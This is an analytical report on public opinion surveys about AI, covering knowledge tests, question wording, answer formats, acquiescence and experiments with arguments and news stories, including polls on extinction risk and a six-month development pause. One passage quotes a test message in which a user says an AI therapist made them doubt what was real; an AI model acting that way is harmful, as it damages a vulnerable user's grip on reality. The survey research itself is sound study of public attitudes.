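| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |

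More people thought AI was used in social robots than in Google Translate, which ran on AI and had hundreds of millions of users. People also didn't recognize that machine learning, in which software learns from data, is a branch of AI. Anything that uses machine learning therefore uses AI, but 45% said that Google Search used machine learning and only 36% said that it used AI.

Such figures don't measure only knowledge, as the robotics column shows. About a third of the people asked to pick the technologies that use robotics did not pick industrial robots, though some of them must have known that robots involve robotics. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* show that people who left out items with "robots" in the name tended to have unusual completion times, a sign that they weren't paying attention. Low scores on other knowledge tests may also come partly from people hurrying through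 a survey.

Surveys taken years apart are harder to compare because what people picture as AI has changed. Someone who disliked AI in 2018 may have been thinking of a robot, and in 2026 she may be thinking of ChatGPT. If her answer changes, she may be judging something new without having changed her mind.

### Two polls that seem to disagree

In 2025, the polling firm Ipsos found that 42% of Americans agreed and 41% disagreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In a Pew survey the same year, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven compared these results in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* and offered an explanation. The firm sells AI-led interviews, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary surveys miss something.

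On October 30, 2025, Second Raven asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Most had been thinking about tools like ChatGPT and how AI affected them personally. Among people who thought only about these personal effects, 62% agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of the sample who had also thought about society, often about lost jobs or privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

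Second Raven says that what people had in mind "determined entirely" how they answered, but the interviews can't show this. The firm didn't assign people at random to think about themselves or society, and it asked about their thoughts only after they had answered. A person who had just said that AI does more harm than good may have mentioned unemployment because it was a respectable reason. The reversal is also uncertain, because chance could explain the gap between 31% and 39% in the second group, which had about 180 people. The drop in agreement from 62% to 31% is too large to be chance, whatever caused it.

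Second Raven also didn't reproduce the even split it wanted to explain. In its sample, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. The answer options may have differed, since 30% took neither side, compared with 17% in the Ipsos poll. The firm didn't ask the Pew question either, so its interviews can't show what people have in mind when they answer it. Pew asks about the increased use of AI "in daily life", which should, if anything, make people think of themselves.

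The same people could have produced both the Ipsos and Pew results without contradicting themselves, because Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that a median of 42% across 25 countries chose that answer. Suppose that, of the 42% who saw more benefits in the Ipsos poll, 10 points were more excited and the other 32 were equally concerned and excited. If all 41% who disagreed were more concerned, along with about half of those who took no side, the result would match Pew's 50% who were more concerned than excited and 10% who were more excited than concerned.

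Other surveys also show people holding both views. In July 2026, 45.4% of respondents in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 69.5% expected unintended harmful outcomes. At least about 15% must therefore have agreed with both statements. According to a summary of Ipsos's 2026 international study, on a website of the Social Science Research Council, people who are excited about AI are often also nervous about it.

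Second Raven's distinction between personal and social effects still explains part of the gap. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 people how AI would affect society and how it would affect them personally over the next 20 years. For society, 16% expected a positive impact and 40% a negative one. For themselves, it was 23% and 31%. The negative side's lead shrank from 24 points to 8, and differences between samples can't be the reason because the same people answered both questions. But more people still expected AI to harm them than to benefit them, so the 62% to 10% result in Second Raven's interviews must be partly due to the rest of the question, which was about products people use now.

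Polling firms, including Ipsos and Pew, get fairly similar answers when they ask about AI's effect on society. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 25% of Americans thought the benefits of AI for society outweighed the drawbacks, while 36% thought the reverse. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 10% called AI's impact on society positive and 35% negative. The even split on products was also not limited to one year, since 39% of Americans had seen more benefits than drawbacks the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). Americans seem to like AI products better than what AI may do to their country, and a single question about "AI" mixes the two opinions.

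### Not knowing how it works and not knowing what one wants

People often have good reasons for wanting things from machines they don't understand. A patient may not know how a painkiller works and still prefer some pain to the risk of addiction. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database can still want it to admit when it is unsure, keep their questions private, and not flatter them. Learning that it works by predicting words would give them no obvious reason to drop these wishes. The low scores on knowledge tests are therefore weak evidence that people have no real preferences about AI, and an even weaker basis for giving their views less political weight.

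Other preferences do depend on facts. A person who believes that a chatbot copies its medical answers from a checked database may want it to state the dose of a drug without warnings. If she learned that it can invent the number, she would still want a correct dose but might change her mind about the warnings. Similarly, people who think programmers write a chatbot's answers may demand that a company delete an offensive one, when retraining is more likely to fix the problem.

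A developer could use a split-sample experiment to find out which preferences people would keep if they were better informed, which a general knowledge score doesn't measure. One group would learn the relevant fact before answering, and the other would not. Medical advice would be a good first topic, because a fifth of American adults told Pew that they ask chatbots for it.

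## Experiments on question wording and answer format

If one poll finds 57% support for a policy and another finds 69%, the difference may come from the wording, but the two polls may also have reached different people in different weeks. A split-sample experiment rules out these other explanations by giving each version of the question to a random group over the same few days, so that the groups contain about the same mix of people. Their answers can still differ by chance.

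How large a difference chance can produce depends on the size of the groups. If a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ people supports a policy under one wording, and a share $p_2$ of $n_2$ people supports it under another, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

When wording has no effect, 95% of experiments will show a difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors, which is about six percentage points with 500 people in each group and support near 50%. Several of the experiments on AI had smaller groups, so they could easily have missed wording effects that would matter in a close vote.

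### A six-month pause on AI development

In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to stop developing certain large AI systems for at least six months. From April 7 to 11, YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens about the idea, using one of three randomly assigned wordings for each person. The plain wording asked only whether respondents would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The letter wording first described the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The balanced wording added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and endangered research with enormous benefits.

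| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57% | 22% |
| Letter | 61% | 19% |
| Balanced | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But with about 333 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of seven or eight points. The letter may have made no difference, or may have raised support by as much as 11 points. A pollster would need roughly 2,400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of four points. The experiment does rule out anything like the 36-point jump in the Cold War question about communist reporters.

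Everyone in the experiment had also just answered questions about whether AI and eight other things might wipe out humanity. Even the people who got the plain wording therefore already had the dangers of AI in mind, so mentioning "profound risks" may have added little. The wording might have made more difference in a survey that began with the question about the pause.

YouGov had also used the letter wording earlier that month, in a poll of 20,810 adults. Support was 69%, eight points higher than for the same wording in the experiment. That gap is probably too large to be chance, and it is larger than any gap between the experiment's three wordings. The earlier poll came shortly after the letter's release, and its other questions were different. Because people weren't randomly assigned to the polls, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

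Rethink Priorities, a research organization, tested a more neutral wording on 2,444 American adults the same month. The question mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and attributed the opposing view to other technology leaders. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who said they didn't know. The neutral option doesn't explain much of the difference, because 24% took no side, compared with about 20% under YouGov's balanced wording. Opposition from technology leaders may be more persuasive than opposition from unnamed critics, though the two polls also used different samples.

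Concern about extinction also barely changed when YouGov rearranged its questions. In the earlier poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but respondents had just read about the letter's "profound risks". In the second poll, YouGov moved the question about the pause to the end and let people answer that AI could not possibly cause extinction, and 46% were again at least somewhat concerned.

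Naming a danger made more difference. Early in the second poll, before it mentioned any cause, 43% were concerned about the end of humanity. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. The second concern implies the first, so at least 23% of the sample either gave inconsistent answers or changed their minds within minutes. YouGov's explanation is that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to express concern. This effect may also have inflated the 46% for AI, since a quarter of the sample expressed concern about extinction by alien invasion.

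### What to call the system

Most people learn what a poll question is about from a word or two, and the choice of word can affect their judgment. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues had 622 people, mostly in Britain, read a short story about a worker who was either assigned to check a machine part or given a performance rating based on recordings of his calls with customers. The researchers randomly varied who or what made the decision: artificial intelligence, an algorithm, an automated system, a computer program, a robot, a sophisticated statistical model, or a human manager.

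People rated decisions as fairer overall when they came from an algorithm or a statistical model than when they came from AI. They also trusted the algorithm, the robot and the statistical model more than AI. But no term got the best ratings for every task. The statistical model got the most favorable ratings of any system for judging a worker's performance and the least favorable for assigning work.

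The term made no difference to ratings of *procedural justice*, which covered matters such as freedom from bias. Langer and colleagues measured fairness and trust with one question each but procedural justice with seven, and they suggest that a term's effects may cancel out over several questions. We would expect this from Achen's account of measurement error. Another possible explanation is that people judge procedures by something other than the machine's name, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

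Langer and colleagues also argue that a researcher's choice of term could affect whether a study confirms earlier work. When the task was to assign work, people trusted AI, the algorithm, the automated system and the statistical model significantly less than the manager, but their trust in the robot and the computer program was not significantly lower. This is weak evidence because only about 44 people read each combination of term and story. With groups that small, the difference from the manager can be significant for one term and not for another even if people regard the two terms in the same way.

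In a separate experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten terms without any description of a system. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed and 36% in how easily people could picture it, but only 11% in how complex it seemed. These figures overstate the effect of wording, since a computer is easier to picture than a statistical model.

The same people then rated how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, and the ten terms made no significant difference. The task mattered far more. On a five-point scale, predicting the weather scored about 1.8 points higher than diagnosing mental illness, while the scores for any two terms differed by less than 0.2 points. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

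Writers can also keep the name of a technology and change the verbs that describe it. Critics of *anthropomorphic language*, which describes machines in human terms, worry that it makes people overestimate AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Americans seven or eight pages of edited articles about either large language models or the recommendation systems that suggest what to watch and buy. One version noted that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and 815 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed a reading test.

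A nonsignificant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of five in favor of "no effect" means the data are five times as probable if the language makes no difference as if it does. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI and views of its impact on society. It was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

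The results for each technology alone were less decisive. For language models, the evidence favored no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly suggested an effect on the question about teachers. Of the 815 participants, 97 had instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of AI's impact on society became clearly more negative. So reading could change people's answers within a single session, though human-like wording did not. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could still build up over years of reading such language.

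The two sets of results are compatible. Readers of the story about Chris knew hardly anything about the system except its name, so the name strongly influenced which considerations came to mind. Hou's participants had the same several pages of facts in both versions. Most poll questions are closer to the story about Chris in how little information they give.

A Monmouth University poll from early 2023 may show the effect of a loaded description. It described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% about equal amounts. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good, 31% more harm, and only 19% in the middle. Its question had more grades of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way no longer had to choose the middle. But even adding the full 27-point drop in the middle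 group to Monmouth's 9% would bring "more good" to only 36%. The description of AI and the different samples may each explain some of the remaining gap. Comparing polls that differ in several ways at once, like these two or the Ipsos and Pew questions on AI's benefits, can't show how much each difference matters.

### Dates, percentages and odds

People find it much harder to estimate the probability or date of a future development than to say whether they favor a pause, and their estimates depend on the form of the question. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when AI systems would be able to perceive and feel things from their own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Some respondents gave a probability for each of three dates. Others gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The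 table shows the median answers.

| Question | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Probability by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year when probability reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when probability reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when probability reaches 90% | 2075 | 2100 |

Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance at 70% by 2100, while those who gave years put it at 90% by then. The gap was wider among the public, whose median answers were 60% by 2100 when they gave probabilities and 90% by 2075 when they gave years.

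Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers to compare the two formats directly, and found no significant difference in the median forecasts. The format therefore seems to affect the high end of people's forecasts more than the middle. One likely cause is that people who had to name years could not answer "never". When the public were asked about this separately, their median answer was a 25% chance that AI systems would never have such experiences. At least half of them therefore gave an answer that rules out a 90% chance by any year, yet the question required people to name a year for 90%.

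*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar effect in an earlier survey of AI experts. Their forecasts on every prediction question changed depending on whether they were given years and asked for probabilities, or given probabilities and asked for years. Since nobody knew which format gave more accurate forecasts, the researchers averaged the two.

The largest format effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to a discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. But the two versions also showed people different examples of probabilities, which may have affected what they thought a normal answer looked like, so the odds format may explain only part of the difference. An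 employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, and expected it to be smaller among experts who already had considered views.

People struggle to estimate very small probabilities even in a good answer format. Avital Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, explains that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but overestimate it when asked to think about it. A survey about extinction asks them to think about such a chance. One remedy the post proposes is to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

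Forecasts sometimes change for good reason when the question changes. In YouGov's second poll, which set no deadline, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities set deadlines, and 22% thought this at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten. The answer labels differ, but people gave lower figures for shorter periods, as they should.

### An informal poll about extinction

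AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, varied both the answer format and the arguments in a poll described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* The post's author calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it lacked careful analysis and error checking. About 570 Americans took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated how likely very advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or take away most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

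People gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider, or clicking a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. AI Impacts thinks this is because two of the buttons covered answers under 5%, which made low answers seem normal. Across all formats, the mean estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, so a journalist could make the public seem more than twice as fearful by reporting the mean instead of the median.

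People who used the slider changed their estimates most often between the first and the second, both up and down. Much of this was probably measurement error, because it's hard to set a slider to exactly 37 again if you've forgotten your first answer. People who clicked a button to choose a range changed their answers about as often as those who typed a number, which is odd, since a small change of mind would usually leave them in the same range.

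In the first round, AI Impacts presented each argument for worrying about AI with counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 kept them the same. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments for the main round, in which 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The average rose by only about 1.3%.

A split of 21 to seven would arise by chance about once in 80 tries, so the fall in the first round was probably real. The small rise in the main round is less certain. The difference between the rounds is too large to be chance. But AI Impacts did not assign people to rounds at random, so something other than the counterarguments may have contributed to the difference.

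One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. It was also the third worst at raising estimates, so people at least partly recognized that it was irrelevant. The exact ranking means little, because all eleven arguments scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 and each had only about 45 readers in the main round. But a real argument for extinction should have scored well above one about music.

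An argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument included 5% as an example of the experts' estimates. Someone who had just answered 20% could reasonably move down toward that number. Other answers are harder to defend, such as that of a participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

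These results suggest that many people don't have a number in mind before a pollster asks for one. They may well feel that advanced AI is dangerous, but they have to turn that feeling into a percentage to answer the question, and the percentage they give depends partly on whether they answer with buttons or a slider.

### Agreeing, disagreeing and not knowing

Many surveys about AI present a statement and ask whether people agree. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement, which is called *acquiescence*. Pollsters can estimate how common it is by giving one random group a statement and another group its exact opposite. Suppose 75% of the first group agree that AI requires regulation, and 40% of the second agree that it does not. If everyone took a side and nobody acquiesced, the two figures would add up to 100, so the extra 15 points represent people who would agree with either statement.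 Subtracting them from the 75% leaves 60% who favor regulation, or about 71% of the remaining 85%. The original statement therefore overstated support by only about four points. But if the remaining 85% had been evenly split, 57.5% of the first group would still have agreed, and the public would have appeared to favor regulation.

The agree-disagree format is still in use. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people how far they agree or disagree that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The question could instead have offered a choice between two positions, which would give people no single statement to agree with. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several formats, including a neutral choice, a yes-or-no question, and requests to agree or to disagree. It tests language models, so its results can't show how people answer, but a pollster could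 use the same design.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, does not seem to explain the public's support for AI regulation. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 66% of the public agreed that governments should immediately regulate AI systems with subjective experience, and 70% disagreed with the statement that governments should never regulate them. The two statements are not exact opposites, so they can't give a precise estimate of acquiescence, but most people evidently paid attention to what the statements said. A YouGov poll that did not use the agree-disagree format also found broad support, with 41% wanting AI to be much more regulated and 30% somewhat more.

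Pollsters disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" or neutral option. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, left out the neutral option when it asked for people's views on remote work. It cites 2002 research in which Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that such options let people avoid the effort of thinking. But Converse's account suggests that without such an option, people with no opinion have to make one up. For an unfamiliar question about AI, an invented opinion seems the worse error, because the pollster can't identify it afterwards.

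Counting or excluding unsure respondents also changes the reported level of support. Under YouGov's plain wording, 57% of all respondents supported a pause, compared with 72% of those who took a side. Frequent users of AI tools were much less likely than others to be unsure. They were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause and more likely to oppose one, so their answers give no sign that most unsure people lean toward one side.

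Questions about regulation rarely mention its drawbacks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes a drawback when it asks about working with other countries "even if this reduces" national sovereignty, but not when it asks about AI regulation. YouGov's balanced wording came closest, since it told people that critics feared losing enormous social and economic benefits, and support held at 60%. But respondents could easily dismiss this as one side's claim, and the wording didn't mention anything they would have to give up themselves. A question in which regulation meant a higher price or a two-year wait for a medical tool would be a harder test of support.

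### Support for caution and the choice of a policy

Broad support for caution is much more stable than people's numerical forecasts. GovAI found that 92% of respondents in 2023 agreed that AI needs careful management, up almost four percentage points from 2017. This support is stable partly because the question is vague. Hardly anyone would oppose managing a powerful technology carefully, and people who agree with the statement can have entirely different rules in mind.

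Support for regulation varies more when a poll names a particular institution. In late 2022, a Harris and MITRE poll found that 82% of Americans supported government regulation of AI. Monmouth then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favor and 41% opposed. A few months later, Rethink Priorities used almost the same wording and found 70% in favor and 21% opposed. All three polls found majority support for regulation, but only two suggest that a politician could propose such an agency without much opposition.

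People were even more divided about AI systems with subjective experience when they had to choose a policy. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 85% agreed that developers should begin putting safeguards in place now, though the statement did not specify the risks. 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31% disagreed. Only 31% agreed that governments should ban them, while 41% disagreed. People can consistently want companies to hold back and still distrust government bans. But a pollster who asked only one of the last two questions could report that the public leaned toward or against stopping the technology, depending on which one they asked.

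## Experiments that give people arguments, facts or news stories

If changing one word in a poll question changes someone's answer, the attitude behind it is probably weak. Someone who answers differently after reading that a fraud-detection program wrongly accused thousands of Dutch families may simply have learned something. Both effects can look the same in a table of results, as a gap of a few points between randomly assigned groups. But a developer should treat them differently, because better questions would remove the wording effect, while the effect of the news story suggests that people might give more useful answers if they knew more.

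Three checks help to tell whether a change in someone's view comes from learning or from instability. A change that comes from learning should still be there days or weeks later. It should be limited to the subject they read about, so that reading about the accuracy of AI changes views on AI but not on gun laws. It should also survive a decent argument for the other side. None of these checks is conclusive. People can remember a falsehood for years and forget things they once understood. They may also give up a new view because the counterargument was better, which is learning too.

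### Assigned to a job by an algorithm

One experiment, which began in February 2023, allows two of these checks. Researchers recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid them 80 cents to answer a survey on social issues. Some questions asked whether a predictive algorithm should replace a human in decisions such as where police patrol, who gets parole and who receives food stamps. Most answers were unfavorable to the algorithm. The survey also included unrelated questions so that workers wouldn't guess its purpose.

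At the end, the researchers offered two follow-up jobs. One was cataloging short texts for $1. The other was rating comments for $3, which the researchers described as suitable for competent people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later, the workers learned which job they had. A random half were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and the rest were told that a named member of the hiring team had. The researchers also assigned the jobs at random, and told the workers who got the $1 job that they were less suited to the better one. The two jobs actually differed only in their label and pay.

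The workers noticed who or what had judged them. One complained, "Algorithms have bugs sometimes. It's not my fault," and another wrote, "Daniel is clueless about me." Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put less effort into the job. But their views on AI in public policy didn't change, either right after the job or several days later. Being rejected by the algorithm didn't change those views either.

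The researchers combined eight policy questions into an index of these views. Having an algorithm as boss moved the index by 0.001 to 0.010, depending on the analysis. The most precise estimate rules out an average effect larger than about 0.025.

This is evidence that attitudes are stable. A survey question about algorithms should bring a recent grievance to mind, yet these workers' grievance didn't change their answers about who should decide on parole. They had lost only two dollars, though, and someone who lost a mortgage because of an algorithm might answer differently.

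### Eight comments and a week's wait

The job contained a second experiment. Each worker read eight expert comments and rated how positive or negative they were. Workers were randomly assigned comments that were mostly hopeful about AI, mostly critical of it, or about future fashion trends. In one hopeful comment, an expert argued that AI might judge more consistently than people, who get tired and emotional. In a critical one, an expert warned that software can discriminate through neighborhood or job history even if it doesn't use race. Seven of the eight comments leaned the same way, and the eighth leaned the other way to check whether workers were reading.

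Four to seven days later, the workers received an invitation to what looked like an unrelated survey from a different employer, and 1,502 completed it. Those who had read the hopeful comments about AI scored 0.043 to 0.045 higher on the policy index than those who had read about fashion.

The index probably runs from about 0 to 1, which would make the shift of 0.04 about four points out of 100. The researchers call the index standardized, which usually means that one unit is a standard deviation. But an effect of 0.04 standard deviations would be trivial and too small to detect with 1,500 people, and this effect was statistically significant.

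Some of the largest changes on single questions were in support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. The hopeful comments made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support this, and the critical comments made them 8 points less likely. The comments also affected support for using AI in decisions about food stamps and homeless shelters, but had little effect on support for using it in decisions about parole and restraining orders, where support was lowest to begin with.

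The change in attitudes mostly depended on what people read. Workers who read about AI didn't change their views on background checks for gun buyers or quotas for women on company boards. Cheerful comments about fashion didn't make readers keener on algorithms, so a good mood can't explain the result. Among those who read the hopeful comments, 26% found the one about accuracy most convincing, 21% chose the one about safety at work, and only 7% chose the one about humans getting tired and emotional.

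Workers who had been skeptical of AI became more favorable after reading hopeful comments, and workers who had favored it became less favorable after reading critical ones. Many psychologists would have expected both groups to accept the comments they agreed with and dismiss the rest. The researchers concluded that people are open to learning about AI and that the public could therefore play a meaningful part in overseeing it. They also suggested that people may be this open because their attitudes toward AI are not deeply held while the subject is outside party politics.

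Both explanations can be true. The workers responded to reasons, which is better than responding to the order of the questions. But they were given those reasons at random, and workers who got the critical comments moved the other way. Anyone who picks seven of the eight comments can predict which way opinions will move, so we can't tell from the results what these workers would think after hearing both sides fairly.

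The experiment also has practical limits. The researchers invited 2,375 workers and many dropped out, though the main findings held even when the researchers assumed that dropouts had kept their original views. The one-week wait was longer than in most such experiments but still short, and Battiston and colleagues found that the political speeches they tested had no effect on policy views after a couple of months. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which was newly released. People who now use chatbots every day may have more considerations of their own, so eight comments from strangers might influence them less.

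### Large changes in beliefs, small changes in policy views

Longer texts can change people's beliefs about AI quite a lot, at least for a few minutes. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, randomly assigned groups read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One article described benefits of AI for health, jobs, public safety and schools, and the other described risks in the same areas. A comparison group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

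*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI can save energy, for example in heating and cooling buildings, and others read that AI uses as much energy as whole countries. The two experiments used different scales, so the table gives each change as a percentage of its scale's full range.

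| What people read | Change in belief that AI has good effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's benefits | +7% | no clear change |
| Article on AI's risks | −13% | +4% |
| Text on energy AI saves | +10% | −2% (could be chance) |
| Text on energy AI uses | −15% | +3% |

Beliefs changed several times as much as views on regulation. This may be because people's wish for regulation doesn't depend much on whether they expect AI to do good or harm, just as people who like cars still want speed limits. The comparison group in the energy experiment already leaned toward regulation, averaging 42 on a scale from −100 to 100.

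A less interesting explanation is that the belief questions nearly repeated the text. People who have just read that AI saves energy can say yes when asked whether AI is good for the environment, either out of politeness or because they were paying attention. Participants in both experiments answered the questions right after reading, so the results can't show whether the new beliefs lasted.

The figures for the May 2024 experiment may also be somewhat off, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The comparison group had no article to read, so the readers who remained may have been more patient than the people in that group. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other avoids most of this problem, and they differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

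The amount of content people are given seems to matter. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed people a single sentence for or against AI, together with pictures. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the favorable sentence, 55% among those who read the unfavorable one, and 58% among those who read neither. These small differences suggest that not every message shifts opinion much. Kleizen and colleagues, who gave Belgians information about government AI projects in 2023, found that people's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI mattered more than what they had just read.

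In the energy experiment, the texts changed opinions on their own subject and on AI more broadly. People who had read about efficient buildings became more favorable to government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, by 15 points on the 200-point scale, but also more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points. Brodeur and colleagues think people put thermostats and chatbots in one category called "AI". Those who had read about AI's energy use became gloomier about its effect on humanity. In the May 2024 experiment, the article on AI's risks even reduced trust in science.

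Learning that a smart thermostat saves energy gives a person no reason to subscribe to ChatGPT. So these texts partly changed people's general feeling about AI, which then affected their answers on subjects the texts hadn't covered. People surveyed after a week of bad headlines about data centers might be stricter about chatbots too, and a developer would be wrong to read this as a considered view on chatbots.

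Every version of the energy text also lowered people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI and the environment, by about four to five points out of 100. This is a more encouraging sign, because people who only absorb a slogan have no reason to feel less informed. These readers may have discovered that the subject was more complicated than they had thought.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

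Critics argue that stories about AI wiping out humanity distract the public from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. If the critics are right, concern about present harms is unstable, because it would drop whenever newspapers reported a more frightening risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, on one of three topics: extinction, present harms or benefits. A comparison group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across topics.

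In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. People still thought present harms were more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The three experiments tested 69 hypotheses, so a few such results should turn up by chance, and after a correction for this the drop was just short of statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher. Those results rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points, so any distraction caused by extinction stories is very small.

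In the main results, people rated each danger separately, so they could call both serious, much as Pew's voters could call eight issues very important. A legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose which danger to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, accepts that the finding holds for individuals but notes that extinction stories could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms.

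Messages about extinction do badly when people have to choose between messages about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Fifteen times, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about extinction scored lowest. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

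The paper openly aims to find out how to mobilize the public in favor of AI regulation, and it recommends campaigning on everyday harms. The test is useful for that, but it didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or took action. People can find a message compelling without changing their minds, as they did with AI Impacts' argument about music production. Last place also doesn't mean that people are unconcerned. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

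Because each theme had only three messages, one badly worded message can also lower a theme's score considerably. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of one message, in which a user said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked the theme as most compelling about as often as they picked it as least compelling.

### Hearing the other side

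Arguments have more effect when nobody answers them. In AI Impacts' poll, people lowered their estimates of the danger when the arguments came with counterarguments, and Battiston's balanced speech raised demand for political action less than the one-sided warning did. Real debates have two sides, so one-sided experiments probably overstate how much opinion would change in real life.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 was somewhat closer to a debate. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes arguing that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that systems trained on human writing may be better able to interpret human values. The audience asked questions at the end.

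*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

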